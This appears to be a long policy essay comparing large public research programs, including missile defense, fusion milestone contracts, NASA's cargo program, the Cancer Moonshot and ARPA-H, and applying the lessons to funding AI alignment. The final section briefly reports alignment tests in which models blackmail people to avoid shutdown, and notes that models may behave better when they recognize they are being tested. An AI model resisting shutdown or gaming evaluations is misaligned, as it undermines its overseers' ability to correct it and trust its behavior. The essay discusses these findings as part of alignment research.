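Fast-burning missiles are even harder to intercept. A 2025 APS review found that stopping a single fast-burning, solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, according to *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026). Russia and China together may have about 750 long-range missiles. *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that CBO's version would probably fail to stop an all-out attack.

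Guetlein objects that outside analysts just multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). Cheaper rockets and mass-produced satellites could lower the price. CBO also acknowledges that its estimate covers a longer period than the Pentagon's and perhaps a different system (Air Force Times), but it had to invent a design because the government had not published one. Guetlein's office first briefed CBO's analysts only five days before a Senate hearing on September 29, 2026 (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026). At the hearing, Senator Angus King asked which parts of the country the system would protect.

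Congress has already provided $24.4 billion for Golden Dome through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass one-time spending without the other party's votes. Adjusted for inflation, that is about a third of what SDI received in nine years. The administration asked for another $17.5 billion for 2027, almost all of it through the same procedure. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the program's success, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026). The committee's draft bill, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, moves $9.4 billion of the request into the regular defense budget.

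## Paying only for results: milestone contracts with fusion companies

By the time SDI's managers turned away from beam weapons, the government had paid for years of research on them. Under a milestone contract, the government instead promises a fixed sum and pays it only after a company has achieved an agreed result and someone has verified it. The US Department of Energy now supports fusion companies this way, following a NASA program that paid SpaceX to develop a cargo spacecraft.

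The Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025) explains the main steps:

1. A company proposes a fusion pilot plant, and the department decides on the merits whether to accept it.
2. The two sides negotiate a series of milestones. Some are technical, such as testing a magnet, and others concern the business.
3. The company does the work and covers more than half of the cost with private money.
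4. Independent experts check the result against numerical targets.
5. The department pays the agreed sum. A company that misses the milestone gets nothing for it.

### Who pays when a project goes wrong

Suppose a company expects to develop a magnet in four stages that cost $2.5 million each. The government could give it a $10 million grant, pay its costs plus a fixed $1 million fee (a cost-plus contract), offer a $10 million prize for a working magnet, or pay $1 million for each completed stage. The table shows what each side would pay.

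| | Works, costs $10 million | Works, costs $15 million | Fails in the last stage after $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government 10, company 0 | Government 10, company 5 | Government 10, company 0 |
| Cost-plus contract | Government 11, company earns 1 | Government 16, company earns 1 | Government 11, company earns 1 |
| Prize | Government 10, company 0 | Government 10, company 5 | Government 0, company 10 |
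| Milestone payments | Government 4, company 6 | Government 4, company 11 | Government 3, company 7 |

With a prize, the government pays nothing if the magnet fails, but the company has to finance everything until the end, and in a contest a rival may still win. Milestone payments give the company some money along the way, but the government may spend $3 million on a magnet that never works.

Milestone contracts are cheap for the government only if the company has millions of its own to spend, and investors will provide those millions only if they expect the company to eventually sell something. These contracts also give the company a reason to negotiate easy milestones.

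### NASA's cargo program

In 2005 NASA needed a new way to supply the International Space Station because it planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010. Its administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS). According to NASA's official history of the program, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014), the agency usually used cost-plus contracts, gave contractors detailed requirements and supervised them closely. For COTS it described the service it wanted, such as carrying 8,400 kilograms of cargo a year into orbit, and let companies choose the vehicle.

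NASA also hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, who told its engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technology. This contradicted their training, but Marty later praised them for their willingness to listen. In August 2006 NASA promised up to $278 million to SpaceX and up to $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler, which had an impressive design but weak finances. The closest rival had a stronger business plan but a riskier spacecraft.

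Marty's advice turned out to be right. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money and missed a milestone in May 2007, according to Satellite Today (2007). NASA ended the agreement that October, after paying $32.1 million. It had put financial milestones early in the schedule so it could withdraw before spending much. After a new competition, NASA awarded the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences, which could pay its share from its own funds.

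SpaceX first delivered cargo to the station in May 2012, and Orbital followed in September 2013. NASA never had more than 14 employees running the program full time, although over 100 of its specialists advised the companies when needed.

The price was not completely fixed. In 2009 a White House panel recommended more money for the cargo companies, and Congress later added $300 million, or 60 percent of the original budget. A government can easily refuse to pay more when it has an alternative, but by then the Shuttle was close to retirement and NASA was coming to depend on the companies.

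COTS also had two advantages that a fusion program lacks. The first was settled physics. NASA's planners had concluded in 1961 that even a Moon landing required no breakthrough, and by 2006 spacecraft had been reaching orbit for almost half a century. The second was a customer. In December 2008 NASA awarded SpaceX and Orbital contracts for regular deliveries to the space station, more than three years before either company had reached it. Fusion companies have to find their own buyers, as Helion did when Microsoft agreed to buy power from a planned 50-megawatt plant.

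### The fusion program since 2023

The Department of Energy chose eight fusion companies in May 2023 and committed $46 million to their first 18 months of work. The department and the companies then negotiated for a year. The main difficulty, according to *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers* (Behr, 2024), was how much access the government would have to the companies' inventions and trade secrets. Matt Miles of Type One Energy, one of the eight, said that research continued during the negotiations.

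By January 2025 three companies had met technical milestones. Focused Energy had shown that it could focus an ion beam and had modeled a target for laser fusion. Realta Fusion had modeled a magnetic mirror meant to reach an energy gain of at least 5. Thea Energy had narrowed down its designs for a stellarator, a machine that confines plasma with twisted magnetic fields, and had built and run a superconducting magnet coil.

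The coil is the most convincing of these results, because a computer model is only a prediction. Livermore's models predicted that NIF would reach ignition ten years earlier than it did. The companies usually keep their numerical targets secret, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the milestones were.

In June 2025 the department offered $10 million in total to new companies joining the program, and another $15 million for extra research linked to companies in it. Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reports that officials explained the offer on June 4, with short applications due June 12 and full ones due June 27. Officials had to commit the money before the fiscal year ended in September. To avoid another year of talks, they offered newcomers fixed terms on intellectual property.

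The original eight companies were supposed to present early power plant designs and technology plans by about the end of 2025. The department approved Xcimer Energy's in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval of Xcimer fusion power plant preconceptual design* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest of the eight, reports in *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* that the department also approved its designs and plans after a review by 14 independent experts. In October Xcimer finalized an agreement for up to $30.5 million more, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). That is two-thirds of what all eight companies shared in the first phase. Xcimer's next work includes testing full-scale parts of its system.

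The department's final fusion roadmap, published on June 9, 2026, keeps the milestone program and aims for fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s, but suggests that Congress may need to provide more money (Orrick, *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion*, 2026). The 1976 plan also depended on future budgets. Congress has authorized $415 million for the milestone program through fiscal 2027 but had appropriated only $90 million by mid-2024. The companies therefore also bear a political risk, because they can meet every milestone and still find no money for the next phase.

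For 2027 the administration wants to spend more on partnerships with companies and less on fusion overall. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* would raise funding for public-private partnerships, including the milestone program, from $100 million to $135 million. The total fusion science budget would fall by $50 million to $755 million. The American contribution to ITER would fall by $93 million, more than the overall cut. A separate $10 million request would pay for a new Office of Fusion to coordinate the department's work.

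### Did the public money attract the private money?

Between their selection and January 2025, the eight companies raised over $350 million in private money, about $7.60 for every dollar the government had committed. The department said the program "acts as a catalyst" for private investment. Colleen Nehl, who manages the department's partnerships with fusion companies, cited the same figures when she reopened the program and said further awards might offer taxpayers a strong return.

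The ratio doesn't show that the awards caused the investment. The department chose companies that experts found credible, and investors were probably looking for the same thing. It also required companies to pay at least half of their costs, so some of the private money was a condition of getting federal money. The awards came five months after NIF's ignition shot, which may have attracted investors by itself. Only three companies had passed a technical milestone by January 2025, so the government could have paid out only part of the $46 million by then.

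Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the clearest case against the claim. It had reported about $2 billion in backing by the time of a 2023 industry survey, before it could have earned any milestone payment. An equal share of the $46 million would have been less than $6 million, or about 0.3 percent of that backing. *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts private fusion investment at more than $13 billion, and at least nine of those 17 companies were not among the original eight. The department's later count of private money, in its 2027 request, is $386 million, all raised by just four of the teams.

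An award could matter much more to a small company. Xcimer had declared only $12 million in capital in the same 2023 survey, so an equal share would have increased that by nearly half. Investors may also value the government's expert reviews, because few of them can judge plasma physics themselves. Thea, one of the first companies to pass a review, raised another $100 million in 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Thea Energy Raises $100 Million in New Funding to Advance Fusion Technology*), though it might have raised the money anyway.

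NASA's support for space companies had mixed results. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without it the company would "probably be limping along". Rocketplane Kistler could not find enough investors even with NASA's approval and a promise of $207 million. NASA also gave technical advice, but no money, to five companies that had lost the first competition. Three of them ended their agreements in 2008, and one, SpaceHab, said it could not meet its milestones with internal funds alone. This suggests that the payments mattered more than the association with NASA, though NASA had already judged these companies weaker.

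A better test would compare companies that barely won an award with those that barely missed one, as economists have done with NIH grants, but eight winners are too few for that. The program probably helped some smaller companies raise money sooner, but it can't explain most of the $13 billion.

### What a milestone can specify

A funder can set milestones only for results it can describe in advance. Fusion is mature enough for officials to specify many of them, such as the strength of a magnet, the energy of a laser or the contents of a power plant design, and for experts to check whether the company has delivered them.

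An agency can't write a milestone for a discovery that nobody expects. In 1981 it could have promised a fixed sum for reaching a certain triple product, but not for discovering H-mode, a better-insulated plasma state that the ASDEX team found unexpectedly the following year. If the virus program had paid only for a verified human cancer virus, the government would have saved a great deal of money when the candidate viruses of 1971 failed. But contractors would have had little reason to look for cancer genes in healthy cells, which turned out to be more important.

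A funder can partly get around this by paying for a well-designed experiment, such as exposing steel samples to a set dose of neutrons, whatever the result. But this is close to an ordinary research contract, and private investors have little reason to pay half the cost of knowledge their competitors can also use. Conner Prochaska, who directs ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk technology, similarly says in Nuclear News' *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026) that venture capital pays companies to build a product, "not to solve the fundamental science challenges" that come first.

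The department pays for some of that science separately, through teams at universities and national laboratories. In September 2025 it announced $134 million, most of it for such teams. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the sum "a drop in the bucket" in Inside Climate News' *Department of Energy Allocates $134 million for Fusion Funding*. He said that scientists still can't keep a very hot plasma stable without destroying the structure around it, and that most current projects lack the seriousness that nuclear development requires. His criticism of companies funded by venture capital applies to the milestone program's members, though he was not talking about that program in particular.

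The companies usually answer doubts about public support by saying that they carry most of the risk. Miles said in 2024 that Type One would receive money "only after we prove we meet the milestones". Conner Galloway, Xcimer's chief executive, also stresses that most of the investment and risk stays in the private sector. This answer deals well with the fear of wasting public money, but less well with Lyman's doubts about the physics. If none of the companies can control its plasma, taxpayers will have lost little, but there will still be no fusion power station.

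They might not learn much from the failures either, because a company can keep its results secret. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned power plant, with some support from the milestone program. A funder that wanted more such papers could make publication a milestone, though the year of negotiation over trade secrets suggests that companies would demand a lot in return.

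## Relaunching with new institutions: the Cancer Moonshots and ARPA-H

The United States has also tried milestone payments in medicine, through the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). President Joe Biden proposed the agency in 2021 as a way to "end cancer as we know it". He had launched the Cancer Moonshot campaign as vice president in 2016, and he relaunched it in 2022, the year Congress created ARPA-H.

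### A small addition to a large budget

The first Moonshot aimed to make ten years' progress against cancer in five, according to NCI's *The Cancer Moonshot*. A new panel of experts made ten recommendations, whereas the 1970 panel had listed 103 promising areas. The recommendations included a research network for immunotherapy, maps of how tumors develop, better sharing of patients' data and wider use of proven prevention. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which authorized $1.8 billion over seven years for ten research areas, as OncLive's *Big Hopes for Big Data* reported. In the immunotherapy network, 31 lead scientists at 19 institutions studied how tumors in adults interact with the immune system, according to ONS Voice.

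The table combines figures from NCI's *Cancer Moonshot* and NCI's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President’s Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*.

| Fiscal year | NCI appropriation (millions) | Moonshot part (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5,689 | $300 | 5.3% |
| 2018 | $5,965 | $300 | 5.0% |
| 2019 | $6,144 | $400 | 6.5% |
| 2020 | $6,440 | $195 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | $6,560 | $195 | 3.0% |
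| 2022 | $6,913 | $194 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | $7,320 | $216 | 3.0% |
| Total | $45,031 | $1,800 | 4.0% |

Excluding Moonshot money, NCI received $1.9 billion more in 2023 than in 2016, not adjusted for inflation. That extra money in 2023 alone exceeded what the Moonshot provided over seven years. The Moonshot added too little money to be a good test of crash funding.

It is also hard to say whether the Moonshot met its goal, because nobody had defined a year's progress. In their midpoint review, *The Cancer Moonshot*, NCI leaders Sharpless and Singer believed it was well on its way to helping patients. Cancer death rates did fall faster, by 2.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2019 compared with 1.4 percent from 2000 to 2015. But the faster decline began before the first Moonshot grants, and much of it came from lung cancer, whose death rate fell by 4.7 percent a year from 2014.

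### Halving the death rate by 2047

In February 2022 Biden set a goal that anyone can check: cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years. If the rate falls by the same share r every year, then

(1 − r)²⁵ = 0.5, so r = 1 − 0.5^(1/25) = 0.027

The rate has to fall by about 2.7 percent every year. The table shows where slower declines would lead.

| Yearly decline | When it occurred | Total fall after 25 years | Years needed to halve the rate |
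|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Average, 1991–2023 | 28% | 53 |
| 1.4% | 2000–2015 | 30% | 49 |
| 2.3% | 2016–2019 | 44% | 30 |
| 2.7% | Needed for the goal | 50% | 25 |

If the country could keep up the pace of 2016–2019, it would reach the goal only about five years late. But that pace covers only four years of data and depended on falling lung cancer deaths. Prostate cancer deaths fell by 3.4 percent a year until 2013 but by only 0.6 percent a year after that, and the death rate from pancreatic cancer was rising.

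The NCI researchers who calculated these trends thought the goal might be achievable, largely through methods doctors already had. They wanted less smoking, more colonoscopies, more hormone therapy for breast cancer, and more testing and treatment for hepatitis B and C, which cause liver cancer. They also wanted new drugs and screening tests, especially for pancreatic, prostate and liver cancer. Like Sidney Farber's argument in 1971, their view supports spending on medical care more than it supports a surge in research.

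### When the Moonshot money ended

Congress had passed the Cures Act almost unanimously, but in March 2024 it declined to renew the Moonshot's funding, as the journalist Erin Schumaker reported. NCI lost the $216 million it had received for the Moonshot in 2023 and gained $120 million in its ordinary budget, so its total fell by $96 million, or 1.3 percent. It still had $117 million of unspent Moonshot money to use in 2024.

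That year NCI funded established scientists' applications for its main research grant only if they ranked in the best 10 percent, according to NCI's *Budget Fact Book for Fiscal Year 2024*. The cutoff was 11 percent in 2021, when the Moonshot was still running. So there was no hard landing like the one after the NIH doubling, mostly because funding had risen so little beforehand.

Biden then asked for $1.5 billion in new Moonshot money for 2025, according to AACR's *Cancer Policy Monitor* (2024), but Congress kept NCI's budget flat. The next year President Trump's administration proposed cutting NCI to $4.5 billion, a far greater threat than the loss of the Moonshot money. Congress gave NCI $7.35 billion, and the administration has asked for almost exactly the same amount for 2027.

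### Why Biden wanted another agency

Patient groups had long wanted a health agency modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Pentagon set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and which helped create the internet and GPS. In *A DARPA-like culture at NIH can drive biomedical and health advances* (2021), Biden's science adviser Eric Lander, NIH director Francis Collins and colleagues made the administration's case for copying DARPA. They argued that some good ideas are too risky, expensive or applied for NIH grants and too far from profit for companies to fund.

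Lander's favorite example was a set of molecular "ZIP codes" that could deliver a drug to any chosen type of cell. Cancer drugs would then do less damage to healthy tissue. He doubted that NIH reviewers would fund such a project, and no company could collect all the benefits of a tool that every drug maker would use. Some Republicans replied that this sort of work belonged in the private sector.

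The NIH's advisers and Norman Sharpless, then NCI's director, worried about money. Biden's 2022 budget requested $6.5 billion for ARPA-H but only $175 million more for NCI, and Sharpless warned that this would mean fewer grants, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. In the end Congress gave NCI about twice the increase Biden had requested and gave ARPA-H $1 billion.

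### How a program works

ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) describes a system built around individual program managers:

1. The agency hires a technical expert as a program manager for three to six years.
2. The manager chooses a health problem and answers a set of questions that George Heilmeier devised while running DARPA in the 1970s. They cover the aim, the approach, the risks, the time needed and the measure of success.
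3. Once the agency's science board approves the program, the manager selects teams from universities, companies and elsewhere.
4. Specialist officers negotiate a contract with each team, often as an "other transaction", a type of agreement that avoids most federal purchasing rules. The agency can tie payments to milestones.
5. At set points the manager decides whether each team continues or stops.

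An NIH panel scores each grant application separately, and applicants can wait a year for a decision. A program manager can assemble several teams that try different approaches to the same goal, then drop the ones that fall behind. Lander and Collins expected a sizable fraction of projects to fail, and thought an agency without failures would be taking too little risk.

The American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) saw a danger in letting managers cancel contracts with university laboratories, because these laboratories also train students and a cancellation may interrupt that training. A separate problem is that other transactions can leave out the usual public safeguards on patents from government-funded research (Sampat and Cook-Deegan 2021). ARPA-H says it is looking for ways to recover some of its investment when a product succeeds.

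Politicians can stop programs too. In 2025 the Trump administration canceled HEROES, a program to improve preventive care, as part of an effort to shrink the agency's budget, according to FABBS's *New Leadership of ARPA-H and ONR* (2025). FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies, had lobbied for such research. Still, milestones don't protect a program from being canceled for reasons unrelated to its results.

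### Four years of ARPA-H

| Fiscal year | White House request (millions) | Appropriation (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,500 | $1,000 |
| 2023 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| 2024 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| 2025 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 2026 | $945 | $1,500 |
| 2027 | $945 | Not yet settled |

Biden asked for much more than Congress would give, and Trump has asked for less. Congress has provided the same amount for four years, which is easier to plan around than most past surges. Robles (2026) reports in *Baldwin* that in April 2026 Tammy Baldwin, a senior Democratic senator, called the latest proposed cut dead on arrival.

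ARPA-H has found it hard to spend its money quickly. In 2025 it committed 6.9 percent of its funds, about $100 million, within the first year, when its target was 60 percent. It had 27 program managers and wanted 50. Its founders had promised speed, but a new agency might reasonably hold money back until it has managers who can choose projects well.

Alicia Jackson, a former deputy director of DARPA's biology office, became ARPA-H's second director in October 2025. She too has made large promises. In Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China*, she looked forward to technologies that would make vaccines obsolete, and her budget request describes the agency as a "time machine for health".

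Cancer is now one of many subjects at ARPA-H. The EMBODY program aims to train the immune system to attack cancer and autoimmune disease from inside the body, and PCX is building a national data network for childhood cancer. The agency also expects to launch a program on radiotherapy that would work against all cancers. But none of the five sets of results it presented to Congress in 2026 came from a cancer program.

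The results it did present are mostly partial. One team printed a full-sized human heart structure in four hours. Its goal is to print a working heart in under one hour, but the structure does not beat, and making it beat is the hardest part. Other teams regrew a severed optic nerve with electrical stimulation and regenerated damaged cartilage with a single injection. The most complete result has little to do with biology. After a ransomware attack, a team of six to eight people used a prototype system to bring a 20-bed emergency department back online in 34 minutes. Most programs are too new for anyone to expect finished treatments, so we can't yet tell from these results whether the agency works better than the NIH.

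### Does the DARPA model suit biology?

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), the economist Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues argued that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology young enough to improve quickly, in a field where existing funders and companies leave promising ideas undeveloped.

Lander and Collins made a good case that medicine has such neglected ideas. ARPA-H's mission is less clear. DARPA serves one customer, the military, while a new treatment must satisfy regulators, doctors, insurers and patients. Sampat and Cook-Deegan also expected disease groups to compete for the agency's attention. Campaigners for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, had already persuaded Congress to add it to the original list of cancer, Alzheimer's and diabetes. ARPA-H's work now ranges from eye transplants to hospital cybersecurity.

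Azoulay's condition about young technology is harder to apply, because a young technology is different from an immature science. Engineers working on an early laser may get poor results, but they know what to measure and roughly what limits them, while biologists often don't. Even Lander and Collins conceded that biological systems are "more poorly understood than engineered systems".

At a meeting of NIH advisers in June 2021, Shelley Berger, who studies how cells control their genes, asked how a manager could set a timetable for research on the way DNA folds inside the nucleus, since nobody really knew what the folding did. Lander answered that most basic research should stay with ordinary grants. He admitted that his own ZIP codes might need basic research first, because each cell type might not carry a unique surface protein, and a drug might have to recognize a combination of three markers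 instead. A manager could set milestones for testing such combinations but could not ensure that any of them would work.

Supporters could point to successes in biology. The Human Genome Project had a countable target, three billion DNA letters, and the cost of reading a genome later fell from $3 billion to about $500. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NIH supported 32 new testing technologies, which together soon provided two million tests a day. A letter from MIT suggested early detection of pancreatic and ovarian cancer as another suitable problem, because it needs engineers and computer scientists as well as biologists.

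In the successful projects, researchers could tell quickly whether a method worked, even when they had to invent it. The model therefore probably suits instruments, tests, data networks and ways of delivering drugs better than the search for what makes tumors resist treatment. Early detection falls in between, because researchers can measure a test's accuracy within months but may need many years to learn whether it saves lives.

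### What the designers changed from the 1970s

Sampat and Cook-Deegan noted that the argument over ARPA-H closely followed the one in 1971. Advocates again wanted a separate agency, and the NIH's leaders again said that separation would cut the agency off from useful research. The compromise was also similar. The health secretary placed ARPA-H within the NIH but had its director report to him, and Congress kept it off the NIH campus, according to the journal Science. Sampat and Cook-Deegan knew of no strong evidence that either arrangement works better.

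ARPA-H's designers avoided some of the virus program's worst mistakes. The virus program renewed contracts almost automatically, while ARPA-H's teams have to pass regular tests to keep their money. The virus program's branch chiefs also ran laboratories in the field they were funding. ARPA-H's program managers come from outside and leave after a few years, so they have less reason to keep funding a failing program.

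But ARPA-H again puts a few people in charge of a great deal of money. Its 2025 budget came to about $56 million for each program manager, roughly as much, after inflation, as each of the virus program's branch chiefs controlled in the early 1970s. Norton Zinder's committee had wanted independent panels to be able to reject the chiefs' projects, but ARPA-H's designers left those decisions to program managers because they thought panels were too cautious.

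Fixed terms limit how long a bad manager can stay, but they fit biology poorly. Major medical advances often take a decade, as the Los Angeles Times (2021) noted when Biden proposed the agency. A manager who starts a ten-year project will leave before anyone knows whether it worked, and a successor will have to decide whether to stop someone else's project.

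## What the record implies for funding AI alignment

The Alignment Project, one of the largest funds for independent research on AI alignment, has a budget of £27 million (about $36 million). ARPA-H receives that much every nine days. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the fund with money from governments, charities and AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

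### Who pays for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its first round of alignment grants, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The success rate was at most 7.5 percent, lower than the NIH's 13 percent in 2025, though the rate alone doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good. The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and thinks a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

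Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and others from the Alignment Project team have founded a nonprofit called Resolution. It announced a $160 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, more than four times the Alignment Project's total budget. The two sides agreed on the grant within six weeks of their first conversation.

AI companies also do alignment research. OpenAI says it invests heavily in this work but gives no total, so the field's overall budget is hard to estimate.

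Some people want governments to spend far more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that the US government make the leading AI companies cooperate on safety research. The government would also spend several billion dollars to build isolated data centers and train models more powerful than companies could afford, partly to see how such models go wrong. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer to follow the example of Apollo because it was public and civilian. They estimate that a program of Apollo's relative size would cost about $100 billion a year today, but their main goal is American leadership in AI, and safety is only one part of what they want to fund.

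The US government's largest new AI research program, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up scientific research, a goal that does not require research on alignment. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the program, which includes 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The money comes from existing agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

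### Is alignment an immature science?

Whether alignment counts as a mature field depends on which AI systems people want to align. A mature field has a known mechanism, known obstacles and a calculation showing that the goal is within reach.

Researchers who see alignment as mainly an engineering problem can point to measured progress. Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* how the company tests its models. One AI system puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another judges what it does. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this test between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one kind of failure, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown.

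The computer scientist Boaz Barak also expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he doubts that the field lacks only "one clever idea", but he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the growing stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, new models have arrived in fairly small steps, so researchers can correct their methods as they go.

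Resolution's founders argue in their launch announcement that the field lacks a theory to explain when the companies' methods, which work now, will fail. They want an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare given enough training and data. No such proof exists for the neural networks behind today's AI. The founders plan to prove weaker results under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. They admit that every one of their approaches could fail.

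The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Leike calls the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem, because current methods rely on people being able to read and understand a model's work. He wants to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, check it carefully and let it work on the harder problem. Nobody has a calculation showing that this plan would succeed. Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, doubted that even 40 top scientists with ample money could solve alignment in a few years, since nobody had given them enough of a roadmap. Alignment therefore looks immature for systems whose behavior people can't check, though fairly mature for the rest.

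### How well the analogies hold

The Special Virus Cancer Program bet heavily on one unproven cause of cancer. Resolution's founders see something similar at the AI companies, where they think safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets". They compete with those companies for staff, so they have a reason to say this. But OpenAI makes a similar argument for funding outsiders, whose ideas would matter most if today's main methods stopped working on stronger systems. I think the analogy is only moderately strong, because the virus program had almost no evidence from patients, while the companies' methods improve the models people use now. The Alignment Project has also spread its grants across fields from learning theory to economics.

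The shortage of supervisors is a closer match. During the NIH doubling, laboratories hired postdocs faster than universities could create permanent posts, whereas alignment is short of experienced people who can lead a team. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom can each train three newcomers at a time. If new money brings in 100 newcomers, the field can train only 60 of them. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and does not plan to hire beginners who need much mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and leave fewer opportunities for younger ones. Resolution also pays well above nonprofit and academic salaries. If Goolsbee's findings on government research apply here, part of any surge in funding will go into higher pay for people already in the field.

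Large fixed facilities are less of a worry. Resolution plans to buy computing power for small and medium experiments, with no large training runs. The data centers in the 2023 proposal would be a much bigger commitment, but if the research failed, the government could use the computers for something else, unlike Livermore's mirror machine, which nobody had another use for.

Alignment depends on untested predictions at least as much as NIF did. NIF's codes wrongly predicted ignition, and its scientists then had ten years to fix the targets. Researchers aligning a system more capable than any before it must also predict its behavior from that of weaker systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The researchers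 might then get no second attempt. A new model is usually a smaller step than the jump from earlier lasers to NIF, but this helps only if researchers can see each failure and recover from it.

Scores on alignment tests can also improve without models becoming better aligned, just as cancer survival rates rose when screening found more harmless tumors. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it would in ordinary use. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made one model especially likely to recognize tests, and he thinks such recognition explains little of the measured progress.

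Bowkis and colleagues raise a further problem, which is that several tests may share a flaw. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If all five tests have the same blind spot, the chance is one in five. Cancer researchers could eventually check their survival rates against death certificates. Alignment researchers have no comparable check on a system that nobody has deployed, so this analogy is strong and the position in alignment is worse.

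A sudden stop in funding is also quite possible. The British fund's second round has not appeared as promised, and Resolution began with a single funder. About a third of Resolution's grant, $52 million, depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. This resembles a milestone payment, except that one of the milestones is growth. Resolution's founders hope for more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who made money when Anthropic went public. A fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several of these sources at once. But the NIH's hard landing is an imperfect analogy, because AI companies would probably hire many of the researchers who lost their grants, though not necessarily to work on alignment.

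### Short deadlines and rich companies

Irving expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in roughly two to three years, according to Reed's interview summary. If he is right, the case for growing slowly is much weaker. The table compares two ways of doubling a field of 100 researchers. It uses the adjustment-cost formula from the economists who studied the NIH doubling, where *a* represents how disruptive growth is.

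| | Add 20 researchers a year for five years | Add 100 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years in the first 3 years | 420 | 600 |
| Researcher-years in the first 10 years | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Total adjustment cost | 2,000a | 10,000a |

The sudden expansion causes five times as much disruption. Over ten years it produces only 11 percent more research, which doesn't justify the disruption unless growth is very easy. Over three years it produces 43 percent more, and later work can't make up that difference if the research is useful only before superintelligence arrives.

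Irving's deadline is a forecast of when companies will build something dangerous, whereas the 1976 target for conquering cancer was Congress's hope for when researchers would succeed. He could still be wrong by many years, and then a field that expanded in a rush would have paid the higher cost for little benefit.

Private wealth is another difference. In 1971 the federal government could offer cancer researchers more than almost anyone else. Today AI companies have the strongest models, enormous computing power and company shares to offer their staff, which Resolution does not try to match. Resolution's founders also expect outsiders may need expensive security before a company lets them study its best models.

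Public money could replace what AI companies would have spent anyway, as some economists feared NIH grants would replace spending by drug companies. It is likely to add more in subjects the AI companies neglect. OpenAI says AI laboratories have no advantage in many useful kinds of research, and lists conceptual and theoretical work among the subjects outsiders should pursue.

### Experiments that take half an hour

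Some alignment experiments are also very cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems could reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Five AI systems worked on each behavior in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the AI systems built on each other's best attempts for up to 48 hours.

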